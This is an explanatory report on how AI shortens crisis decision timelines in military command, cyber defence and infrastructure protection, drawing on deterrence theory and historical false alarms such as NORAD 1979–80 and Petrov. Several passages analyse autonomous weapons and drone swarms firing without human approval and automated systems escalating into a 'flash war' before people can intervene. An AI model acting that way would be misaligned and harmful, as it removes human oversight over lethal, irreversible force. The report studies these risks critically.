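# How AI shortens crisis timelines in military command, cyber operations and infrastructure protection

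## What a crisis timeline is and where AI shortens it

A crisis timeline is the sequence of steps between the first warning of a threat and an irreversible action. A radar crew tracking an unidentified aircraft goes through one in minutes. A government that sees a neighbour's army gathering at the border may have days. In both cases, people have to notice that something is happening, work out what it means, discuss it, choose and act while they still have a choice. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of this work in military command, in cyber operations and in the protection of power grids and other infrastructure. Does it leave people less time to understand and decide in a crisis, and does that matter?

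Governments mostly want AI's speed. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump directed the US armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Officials usually argue that AI makes commanders' decisions quicker and better. The Global Challenges Foundation's *artificial intelligence* warns that the speed of these systems leaves less time for decisions, which is most dangerous between nuclear-armed states. Both claims could be true, because they may concern different steps of the timeline and different sides of the crisis.

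### The five steps

The steps in a crisis timeline are detection, interpretation, deliberation, decision and action. First, a sensor, log file or analyst registers a change. Analysts then interpret it by working out what changed and what the other side intends. In deliberation, the people involved in the decision compare explanations and options, and may call an ally. Then someone with authority decides, and forces, software or switches carry out the decision. Armed forces do all this through command and control (C2), the people, procedures and systems by which commanders direct forces.

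Software can classify a pattern, flag an anomaly and generate response options in seconds, but judging intent is much harder to speed up, Phua (2026) argues in *AI and Military Decision-Making*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. Taiwan had no trouble detecting the ships and aircraft in Joint Sword-2024A, a Chinese exercise around the island in May 2024. But Phua writes that while governments considered how to respond, it remained plausible that the exercise was a political signal after a presidential inauguration, a threat, or preparation for war.

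Responding also tends to require less confidence than interpreting. A government that does not yet understand what it has detected may still raise its readiness, because doing nothing seems riskier. If it moves aircraft, the other side sees this and has to interpret it in turn. The five steps therefore do not always come in order, and faster warning can start the last step before the second is finished.

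Military writers usually discuss this using the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop of the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. Boyd was using the term by the mid-1970s but did not sketch the loop until the 1990s, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, an article on Slightly East of New, a website about his ideas. The charts in the same site's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010) give the advice that made the loop famous, which is to work at a faster tempo than the adversary, or get inside the adversary's cycle, so that the adversary cannot form a picture that matches events. This advice is meant for winning a fight, but in a crisis that both governments hope to end without one, an opponent who cannot make sense of events endangers both.

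Some officers think AI is changing the loop itself. White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, an article for the US Army War College, argues that observing and orienting are merging into a single automated act of recognition. White's example is the F-35 fighter, whose software combines radar, cameras and data links into one picture on the pilot's visor. A reader's reply beneath the article objects that Boyd saw orientation as the background of experience that determines what people notice, rather than as one step in a sequence, and that a tidier picture may bypass it without making it faster. The objection implies that some of the time saved on interpretation is saved by skipping it.

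### Time available, time needed and slack

Time available is how long a decision-maker has before the threatened event takes effect or an option disappears. Time needed is how long detection, checking, discussion, decision and execution take. The difference is slack:

slack = time available − time needed

Slack is what remains for a second check, a phone call or a change of mind.

In a hypothetical case, State A keeps its aircraft at one airfield, within range of State B's missiles. Missiles could land 75 minutes after the first visible sign that B is preparing to fire. A's staff need 60 minutes to spot the sign, assess it and get the aircraft off the ground, which leaves 15 minutes, enough for a call to B's capital. A then buys software that compares satellite images with B's past exercises. Its staff now need only 40 minutes, which leaves 35. A year later B buys similar software, prepares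 its launches faster, and cuts the 75 minutes to 35, five fewer than A's staff need.

| Minutes | No AI | Only A has AI | Both have AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Interpret | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Deliberate | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Decide | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Act | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Time needed** | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| **Time available** | 75 | 75 | 35 |
| **Slack** | 15 | 35 | −5 |

A is now five minutes short, even though its software is better than it was at the start. If it drops the 15-minute discussion, it has ten minutes of slack, close to what it had originally, but nobody has debated the decision. A slack figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which steps the time needed includes.

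Whether A gains or loses slack depends on the numbers, so this example cannot show which would happen in practice. If B's software had saved B only ten minutes, A would have kept 25 minutes of slack, more than it had before either side had AI. Better sensors might also catch an earlier sign and lengthen the time available. A may not know how fast B has become, in which case cautious planners will assume they have the shorter time, whether or not that is right.

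### What each kind of AI does to the timeline

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) criticizes debates about military AI for lumping together systems with very different uses and faults. The same criticism applies to discussions of how AI shortens crisis timelines.

Object recognition helps with detection. Models trained on images pick out tanks, aircraft or soldiers in live video. Similar tools exist for sound. Primer, for example, markets software that filters music and interference out of intercepted audio, translates Russian speech and summarizes it for the analyst. Such tools cut the time needed for detection, and because they can monitor more feeds than a staff can, they may also increase the time available to respond. But a false alarm can start a crisis timeline when there is no threat.

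Data fusion and option ranking affect interpretation and decision. The software used for this, called a decision-support system, combines data, flags objects, ranks options or drafts plans for a person who decides. Early versions in the 1970s used hand-built decision trees, while current ones learn from data. Current examples include the US military's Maven Smart System and Israel's Gospel and Lavender. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender ranks people by a risk score computed from data such as messaging metadata and changes of address, though most public information about it comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. These systems shorten the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result.

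AI systems also determine what the commander sees. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that people using such systems judge data that an algorithm has already ranked by priority. An analyst who read the raw reports took longer, but might have found the one that did not fit with the rest.

Large language models, which summarise reports and draft briefings, mostly affect deliberation, and it is unclear whether they shorten or lengthen it. For *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) gave a group of experts an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it made its recommendations, and they wanted to weigh its advice against that of the people in the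 room, which made the discussion longer. One workshop with an imaginary assistant is weak evidence, and people who had used such a tool every day for a year might stop asking these questions. Chivvis and Kavanagh themselves expect pressure to follow the system's advice when time is short.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites earlier research that time pressure, high stakes and mental overload make it much worse. A review of studies in *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), which covers emergency medicine, reports that people who have little time to look at a case before they consult an AI rely on its suggestions more, while people with enough time after the advice evaluate it better and follow it blindly less often. Emergency medicine differs from military command, but these findings are a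 reason to think that extra time is valuable in itself, because people check the same advice less well when they are rushed.

Autonomous weapons can take the decision out of the crisis. Interceptors such as the Phalanx gun on warships or Israel's Iron Dome track an incoming missile, predict where it will be and fire. In the pattern White calls "predict-act", the system acts once its confidence in a prediction passes a preset threshold. People set the conditions in advance, so they deliberate about a class of threats instead of the particular one they later face. White's fielded examples of fully automatic action are air defences and the last seconds of a drone's attack. At higher levels of command, the software White describes attaches confidence levels to courses of action, and automatic execution of those courses is more a forecast than an observation.

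How much time a weapon saves depends on the rules for human control as well as the technology. A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop watches and can stop actions the system starts itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that the maker of the Altius drone markets it as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final call on each target. The same drone could therefore act faster or slower depending on which rule applies. Ukrainian firms now sell drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the radio link, which moves the human decision earlier and removes the chance to call the attack off. Wood and colleagues expect that the human may come to look like a "temporal bottleneck" once commanders direct groups of autonomous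 aircraft.

US policy has never required a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the latest revision that the phrase did not appear in Pentagon policy. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it exempts some supervised defensive weapons from the usual senior review. These weapons protect bases and crewed ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", where approving every shot could take longer than the attack. In mid-2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

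The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, where automation affects both sides of the slack equation. An attacker's tools cut the time available. Defenders watch two intervals in particular: breakout time, from an intruder's first access to a network until they move to another machine in it, and time to exploit, from a software flaw becoming known until attackers use it. A defender's tools cut the time needed, for instance by isolating a machine before any analyst has looked at it. In an office, a false alarm means someone loses an afternoon's work. The consequences can be physical with operational technology (OT), which NIST's *operational technology* (2016) defines as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment. Isolating a controller in a power station or a waterworks may stop machinery or the flow of water.

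### More decisions, and two kinds of time

AI can overload a staff by increasing the number of decisions they must make, even if no single case is urgent. Suppose ten reviewers each spend ten hours a day checking proposed targets. If software raises the number of targets from 60 to 600 a day, the time available to check each one falls from 100 minutes to ten. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) credits battlefield AI with reducing analysts' workloads, but also notes that Gospel and Lavender produced targeting recommendations on an unprecedented scale. Whether people get more time per case depends on whether commanders use the gain to reduce analysts' workloads or to produce more targets.

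The distinction between tactical and political time matters even more for judging the evidence. Tactical time runs from seconds to hours, as when a ship is under attack, an intruder is in a network or a vehicle is about to leave a camera's view. Political time runs from hours to weeks, as governments consult allies, send messages and decide whether to go to war. Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, "war"* that scholars have studied AI on the battlefield and neglected AI in the "war-room". Most of the systems above save tactical time. The blockade workshop, the only evidence so far about political time, pointed to a slowdown.

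Fast tactical action can, however, overtake political deliberation. Erskine and Miller describe how a confrontation between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles, or an automated reply to a cyber attack, could in effect start an armed conflict. The cabinet would still have days to deliberate, but only after the conflict had begun. Nuclear command is the extreme case, since leaders can be forced to make a decision of the highest political importance while a missile is in flight. In other cases, much depends on what the fast action is. Phua suggests asking whether others can see it and whether anyone can reverse it. A squadron taking off, for example, may reduce the time for political decisions much more than an internal alert does.

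### Why no single kind of evidence settles the question

Theory can show how a shortage of time might lead two governments into a war neither wanted, but not how often this would happen. Past false alarms and mistaken shootdowns had real stakes, but there are few of them and they mostly predate modern AI. In experiments and wargames, researchers can give one group less time than another and compare the results, but the players know that nobody will die. Simulated crises with language models as players provide evidence of what AI decides. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) observes that earlier writing on compressed timelines lacked such data and had to theorise about how AI would reason in high-stakes crises. These simulations test a model playing a head of state, which is still quite different from a tired staff officer reading a model's summary.

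Reports from current wars describe real use of AI, but much of that use is secret, and Wood and colleagues find that journalists often repeat vendors' marketing. Outsiders studying nuclear command have official documents and expert judgement. Cyber incident data and power grid engineering records contain many exact times, but they cover tactical time and usually involve criminals and equipment faults rather than states in a crisis.

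The answer may also change over time. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, interviewed in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), argues that two opposing views of AI and strategic stability may each be correct at different points in the technology's life. If so, even an accurate study of systems from 2023 could be a poor guide to the systems command posts use now.

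## Theory: why less time might cause war, and why it might not

The worry that haste could start a war is older than military AI. In the late 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two governments that both want peace could still attack each other, each out of fear that the other would attack first (*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling, 1958). *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, works through an answer. Schelling's example is a householder who meets an armed burglar downstairs at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other will. Much current writing about AI and crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, applies the same argument to faster weapons.

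### When striking first looks better

Let p be the chance that an attack is coming. If it is, striking first avoids a loss S. If it is not, striking first starts a needless war, at a cost C. The expected gain from striking is pS and the expected cost is (1 − p)C, so striking looks better when

p > C / (C + S)

Suppose C is 100 and S is 25. The threshold is then 0.8, so the government has to be 80% sure before it strikes. If faster weapons raise S to 100, the threshold falls to 0.5. The values are illustrative, since nobody can put a nuclear war on such a scale, but a larger S lowers the threshold whatever they are. Schelling gives the same condition as odds in a footnote. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, calls the threshold the "critical risk".

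A shortage of time has two effects. If missiles can destroy aircraft before they take off, waiting risks losing them, so S is large and the threshold is low. A government with no spare time also cannot revise the p it formed at the first alarm.

Adding weapons can make this worse. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack could destroy most of them on the ground, so they would do little to deter one. But if the United States struck first, the Soviet Union would face all of them. It would therefore be willing to attack when it was less certain that an American attack was coming. A powerful drone swarm would create the same problem if it were defenceless in its hangar.

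A government that gains nothing by striking first has no reason to hurry. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an essay on how a false alarm might lead to a real attack, Schelling (1960) wrote, "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A meteor that looks like an attack on radar does little harm if the government loses nothing by waiting an hour for better evidence.

Schelling found that two calculating governments either both hold back or both attack, rather than being drawn gradually into war by mutual fear. In one example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. With these values, a government does better to strike only if the chance that the other will attack is above 50%. If both know there is a 20% chance that the other will attack irrationally, neither has a reason to strike, and knowing that the other is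 also worried does not give it one. If the chance rises to 80% for one of them, its rival strikes in self-defence, and because each can foresee this, both attack.

The spiral appears once warning systems make mistakes. A frightened government tells its radar crews to react to weaker evidence, which lowers the chance of missing an attack but raises the chance of launching over a false alarm, such as a flock of seagulls. Its rival, now in more danger from a mistaken launch, does the same, and both end up worse off. An agreement to stop would be hard to police because inspectors can count radars but cannot see how much evidence a crew will require before reacting. Software adds to the difficulty because a state could change a weapon's code back within minutes of an inspection, as Altmann and Sauer (2017) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*.

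### What a second check is worth

In another example with invented numbers, the chance of an attack in any given hour of a crisis is 1 in 10,000. A sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of hours without an attack. Over ten million such hours, it would catch 990 of 1,000 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 990 of its roughly 11,000 alarms, or 9%, would therefore be real.

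A second sensor with the same error rates, but which fails for unrelated reasons, would nearly settle the question. If it also sounds an alarm, the chance of a real attack rises from 9% to about 99%. If it stays silent, the chance falls to 0.1%.

An AI that re-reads the first sensor's data is a much weaker check. If one program mistakes sunlight on a cloud for rocket exhaust, another program that examines the same image may well do the same. The table gives the chance of a real attack after the second check, assuming every kind of check confirms 99% of the real attacks the first sensor caught.

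| Second check | It also raises the alarm | It stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensor | 99% | 0.1% |
| Same data, repeats half of the false alarms | 16% | 0.2% |
| Same data, repeats nine in ten | 10% | 1% |

Re-reading has some use, since a program that stays silent lowers the odds that an attack is real. But a tired staff may treat agreement between two programs as independent confirmation. Using different sensors may not solve this. Horowitz (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to learn from. Developers would therefore have to train warning software on simulated attacks, and programs that learned from the same simulations could share the same blind spots.

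Whether it is worth checking an alarm before striking depends on how much the delay would lose. If C stays at 100 but S is 2,000, because the government's forces are badly exposed, the threshold is below 5%, and by this arithmetic a single alarm, at 9%, is enough to justify a strike. The expected loss from striking at once is about 91, all of it from the likely case that the alarm is false. If the government checks first, and in a real attack the delay would lose a tenth of what a prompt strike would have saved, the expected loss drops to about 20. If the delay would lose everything, it rises to 180. The two options break even when the delay would lose about half. A few minutes of slack can therefore determine whether a government launches on one alarm or waits for another, even though it fears the attack equally in both cases.

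### Machines that react to each other

A flash war is a fight that automated forces start or widen before people can stop it. The term echoes the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped drive down US share prices within minutes. Paul Scharre uses the term as the title of one part of *Army of None*, his book on autonomous weapons, which also includes a chapter on an arms race in speed.

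Altmann and Sauer describe how such a war could begin. Two states in a severe crisis have deployed swarms of armed drones close to each other. A swarm that reacts late may never get to fire, so its software has to respond to signs of attack within a split second, by evading or shooting back. Then the software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or a drone malfunctions and swerves. One swarm fires and the other fires back. Engineers could not have tested how the two swarms would interact, because neither side has the other's software.

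Altmann and Sauer draw a parallel with a civilian case from 2011, when two Amazon sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other and drove the price of a biology textbook to $23.7 million. Nobody had bought the book by the time one seller stepped in. Stock exchanges deal with the same problem by automatically suspending trading for every trader, but no authority can impose such a halt on two hostile states.

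This mechanism requires both sides to own such weapons, station them within reach of each other and let them fire without human approval. Altmann and Sauer accept that it would not work against an opponent who has none. The first losses would also be drones, and governments would still have to decide whether to fight on, probably with hours or days to do so. The exception is a swarm that hits, or could hit, the radars, antennas and command posts on which nuclear forces depend. Altmann and Sauer think the mere possibility of such an attack would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous (a higher S in the terms used above), even if neither was very confident that it would succeed.

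Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, describes a fictional crisis in 2030 in which a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an autonomous Chinese vessel. China's AI classifies the collision as deliberate and recommends sending drones and mobilizing missile defences. Taiwan's systems classify these moves as aggression and deploy coastal missile batteries. A limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours.

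The scenario is weak evidence. Johnson assumes that software on both sides will settle on the hostile reading and that officers will fail to overrule it for two days, which is what sceptics doubt. Johnson also doesn't explain who exchanges nuclear weapons with China, since Taiwan has none. But the scenario does show another way officers could run out of time. They have two days, which is not short, but the speed and volume of the machines' recommendations overwhelm them.

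Horowitz describes how war could start without any machine making a mistake. If conventional war speeds up, a government may fear that it will lose before it can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It may then adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before the enemy's have landed, or authorize subordinate commanders in advance to fire. This could happen even if the rival's AI works poorly, because governments act on what they believe about each other's speed. This route seems more plausible than the drone duel because it requires only anxious planners in peacetime, and the postures they choose would still be in force when a crisis came.

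### How AI could buy time

Horowitz gives as much space to the reasons AI might not lead to war. Ballistic missiles take roughly 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and the defender's software doesn't shorten the flight. If that software detects a launch sooner, leaders have more time to decide. Horowitz suggests that this could "buy back time" and allow slower, more careful thought. Better sorting of warnings could also remove false alarms before they reach anyone with authority to launch.

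The danger of having less time depends largely on what the leader needs the time for. Schelling's essay on accidental war compares two ways of making sure that a country can retaliate. It can detect an attack early enough to launch before the missiles land, or it can build forces that survive the attack, such as submarines and mobile missiles. Either may deter an enemy on an ordinary day, but in an alarm, a country that relies on warning must either launch and risk starting a war by mistake or wait and risk losing its forces. Faster detection eases that choice but does not remove it. A leader whose forces can survive an attack can wait, and the enemy, knowing this, has less reason to fear a hasty launch and can wait as well.

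Schelling also distinguishes systems prone to accidents from systems prone to accidental war. Keeping bombers in the air around the clock may cause more accidents than keeping them on the ground, but a government whose bombers are safe in the air has less need to react to an ambiguous signal. The same distinction could apply to AI, in which case counting a system's glitches would not show whether it makes war more likely.

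The weak point in this argument is that AI might also help to find the submarines and mobile missiles. Drones could follow missile trucks, and sensors in narrow waters could pick up passing submarines. Horowitz doubts that this would be enough for a disarming strike. An attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at once, pass the positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. At sea, small underwater drones have limited power and cannot easily communicate. These are mainly problems of physics and engineering that better software alone would not solve. But losing confidence in its submarines could be enough to make a government jumpy, even if it had not lost any.

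Horowitz also argues that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want control over nuclear use, so neither has much reason to hand warning or launch over to unreliable software. Russia's reported nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, is an exception that Horowitz calls "admittedly a large caveat". NTI's *Risky Business*, a summary of a seminar by Horowitz, presents the view that leaders who trust their retaliatory forces least are the most likely to automate. If so, Horowitz's argument holds best for states that were already fairly safe, and the states with the lowest thresholds for striking would also leave more of the crisis timeline to machines.

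### Why faster predictions may not bring faster decisions

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) dispute the assumption, made in the arguments so far, that AI speeds up decisions as a whole. They treat machine learning as a way to make statistical prediction easier, such as estimating the chance that an object on a radar screen is a missile. According to an article on the paper from Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, a decision also needs data, judgement about which outcomes matter, and action. When prediction gets easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable, and both tend to be scarce in war. A passage reproduced on the website OODA Loop describes the overall effect on decision-making as "indeterminate".

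In the airfield example from the previous section, discussion, decision and take-off account for 30 of the 60 minutes State A's staff need. They would still need those 30 minutes even if software cut the time for detection and interpretation to zero. If the software also produced warnings that somebody had to argue about, the argument would use up some of the time saved.

According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), armed forces that adopt AI will become more complex because they will need people to manage data and make judgements. In this forecast, enemies will attack the data and the judgement, and conflict will involve uncertainty, friction and controversy instead of "rapid robotic wars".

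This is a useful corrective, but there are two ways around the bottleneck of human judgement. First, people can exercise their judgement in advance, as they do with a ship's automatic gun. That works where the data are clean and the goal is simple, so the argument is weakest for tactical decisions and strongest for cabinet decisions. Second, language models can now draft plans and compare options, which they could not do when Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote. This lets models take over some of the work the two reserved for people. A model still cannot determine what a government ought to care about, but a hurried staff might let its ranking of the options stand in for that decision.

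A bottleneck in decision-making is not always a safeguard. If enemy missiles will arrive in 35 minutes, a staff that still needs 60 minutes to deliberate will finish too late, however sound its reasoning.

### Whether generative tools narrow the options

Some writers worry less about how much time leaders have than about which options they consider. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, uses the term "cognitive compression" for a commander who is formally in charge but chooses within limits set by software. A tool that offers three ranked courses of action makes it harder to think of a fourth. If this happens, an extra hour helps less than it used to, because people spend it comparing the listed options.

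A model could instead help planners imagine more possibilities. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, opposes giving AI any authority over nuclear use and quotes a retired US general's warning against significantly accelerating nuclear decisions. But Peters wants models to estimate how an adversary would react. In an invented example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that China does nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii.

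That list might help planners who had thought only of conventional retaliation. But the four figures add up to 100%, and none of them covers a message, a demand or an offer to stop fighting. Peters meant the example as an argument for the tool, but it also shows how easily a list of reactions leaves out the ones that end a crisis. No one could test whether the 2% should have been 10%, because no country has ever been through such a war. A staff could ask the model for ten more possibilities, including peaceful ones, and get them within seconds. The narrowing therefore comes from habit and design as much as from technology, and time pressure makes staff less likely to ask.

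### What each argument predicts

All four arguments are coherent, so only observation can decide between them.

| Argument | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed destabilizes | More states adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to fire; automated forces clash without orders | Automated forces operate close together through tense periods without such clashes |
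| AI buys time | Alarms come earlier, and staffs spend the extra minutes on checks | Staffs act sooner after an alarm and check no more than before |
| Data and judgement set the pace | Detection speeds up, but the time from warning to decision barely changes; staffs grow; enemies corrupt data | Commanders decide much faster with no extra staff and no more errors |
| Generative tools narrow the options | Teams with AI discuss fewer distinct options than teams without it | Teams with AI discuss as many, or more |

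Researchers can test the last of these in experiments with volunteers, but the others are harder to test. For example, a crisis meeting that runs longer than expected would fit both the buys-time argument and the bottleneck argument, unless someone recorded whether the staff spent the time checking the threat or arguing about the software.

Years without a war would be only weak evidence that shorter decision times are safe. Schelling argued that governments that provoke a crisis and get away with it have no more reason to think it safe than someone who has survived one round of Russian roulette. If the chance of a war through haste were 1% a year, there would still be about an 82% chance of no such war in 20 years. Near misses are more common than wars, and their records can show how much time people had and how they used it.

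## Past cases: false alarms, shootdowns and a market crash

The best records of people judging within minutes whether a nuclear attack is under way come from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian headquarters that watches for missiles and bombers. Its warning system produced several false alarms in 1979 and 1980, and officials recorded who did what, often to the minute.

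The system already had the kind of independent second sensor discussed in the previous section. Satellites detected the heat of rocket exhaust, and radars tracked the missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes three levels of telephone conference for comparing the data. Duty officers held the first kind several times a day. The second brought in senior commanders and could lead to airborne command posts taking off. The third, which had never been called, would have included the president.

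### The NORAD alarms

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser. Odom wrote that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that one of three West Coast radars had reported with high confidence a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had actually detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

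The next alarm, on 9 November, looked like an all-out attack. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays defense secretary Harold Brown's account. A test scenario had got into NORAD's live warning display, which showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, noticed that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. A conference of the second kind judged the attack false in under six minutes. By then, the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him, along with ten fighters.

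In a well-known story from a colleague's memoir, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at 3 a.m. by a call about an alarm and was about a minute from calling the president when he learned it was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the incident to November 1979, but Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) connects it with an alarm seven months later.

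The alarm on 3 June 1980 has the fullest timeline. Podvig reconstructed it from several records that disagree in places, including the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*.

| Time | What the displays showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds | |
| 02:27 | | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
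| 02:28 | | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | SAC's display clears | Crews stop engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 02:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 02:39 | | Pentagon calls a first-level conference |
| 02:40 | | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | | Pentagon raises the conference to the second level |
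| 02:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | | NORAD formally confirms there is no attack |
| 02:57–02:58 | | The conference ends, then SAC's alert |

NORAD correctly judged the alarm to be false after three minutes, but ending it took another 30. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts doubted the data within minutes, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts had different numbers. According to the senators, the Pentagon's duty officer called the second-level conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But standing procedures also required an aircraft to take off when that conference was called, which gave the Soviet Union a new sign of alert to interpret.

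A cheap chip caused the fault, in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. NORAD's own display got its data by another route, so its officers could not see the false missile counts that had alarmed their colleagues.

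Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error, SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines within two minutes. The other posts ended their conference two minutes after that, but SAC continued its alert until 17 minutes after the first display. Brown explained in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that SAC did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground could not survive an attack. The crews therefore acted before anyone had interpreted the warning. SAC later told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, which would have taken very little time.

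Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system had worked, because people corrected the machine's error. Podvig concludes nearly the opposite, that a human in the loop guarantees little, because officers with sensor data in front of them kept following their checklists. The two readings mostly concern different steps of the timeline, since the officers interpreted the warning well but were slow to stop acting on it. These alarms also did not come in the middle of a crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarized by the National Security Archive, thinks that high tension or a Soviet missile test at the same moment could have led officers to launch bombers.

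### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

Accounts of the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 rest largely on the memory of the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), Soviet ground radars could give leaders up to 15 minutes' warning, and satellites that entered service that year were supposed to extend this to about 30. That night a satellite reported one launch from the United States, then four more. The most likely cause was sunlight reflected off high clouds over a missile field in Montana, when the sun, clouds and satellite lined up around the equinox.

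Petrov could not quickly check the alarm against a second source, because radars could not see a missile until it rose above the horizon, many minutes after launch. He reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles, and judged the alarm false. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), a newspaper retelling, reports that he relaxed only after the missiles should have landed, about 23 minutes later.

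Popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when they say he saved the world single-handedly. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet forces were organised to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, not on a satellite's warning. Forden and colleagues think the system may have sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically. But Petrov did not know how his superiors would react if he confirmed the alarm, and it is still unknown how they would have reacted.

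His argument was also less reliable than a second sensor. It would have failed in November 1979, when the display showed an attack of the size an officer would expect. The Soviet Union seems to have concluded that a second sensor was more reliable, because the year after his false alarm it apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same missile fields from another angle. Reflected sunlight could not easily cause a false alarm from both angles at once.

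On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian radar crew saw what looked like a four-stage missile with a flight path like that of the US submarine-launched Trident, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the crew. Within minutes, further tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, which resolved the alarm.

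It is unclear how far up the chain of command the alarm went. President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase and followed the rocket's path with his generals. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects assessments of the danger that range from a former CIA official's "single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" to Podvig's three out of ten. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the day after, when Russia wanted to look strong. His account is an informed inference, since no minute-by-minute record is public. The case exposes a weakness in Petrov's rule, because Russian planners had considered an attack that would open with a single missile exploding at high altitude to blind their radars.

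### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers recorded the radar data, so investigators could compare what the equipment showed with what the crew believed. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the decision to fire, and the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats throughout. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft about four minutes before that decision and had less than a minute left to decide once it came within ten miles.

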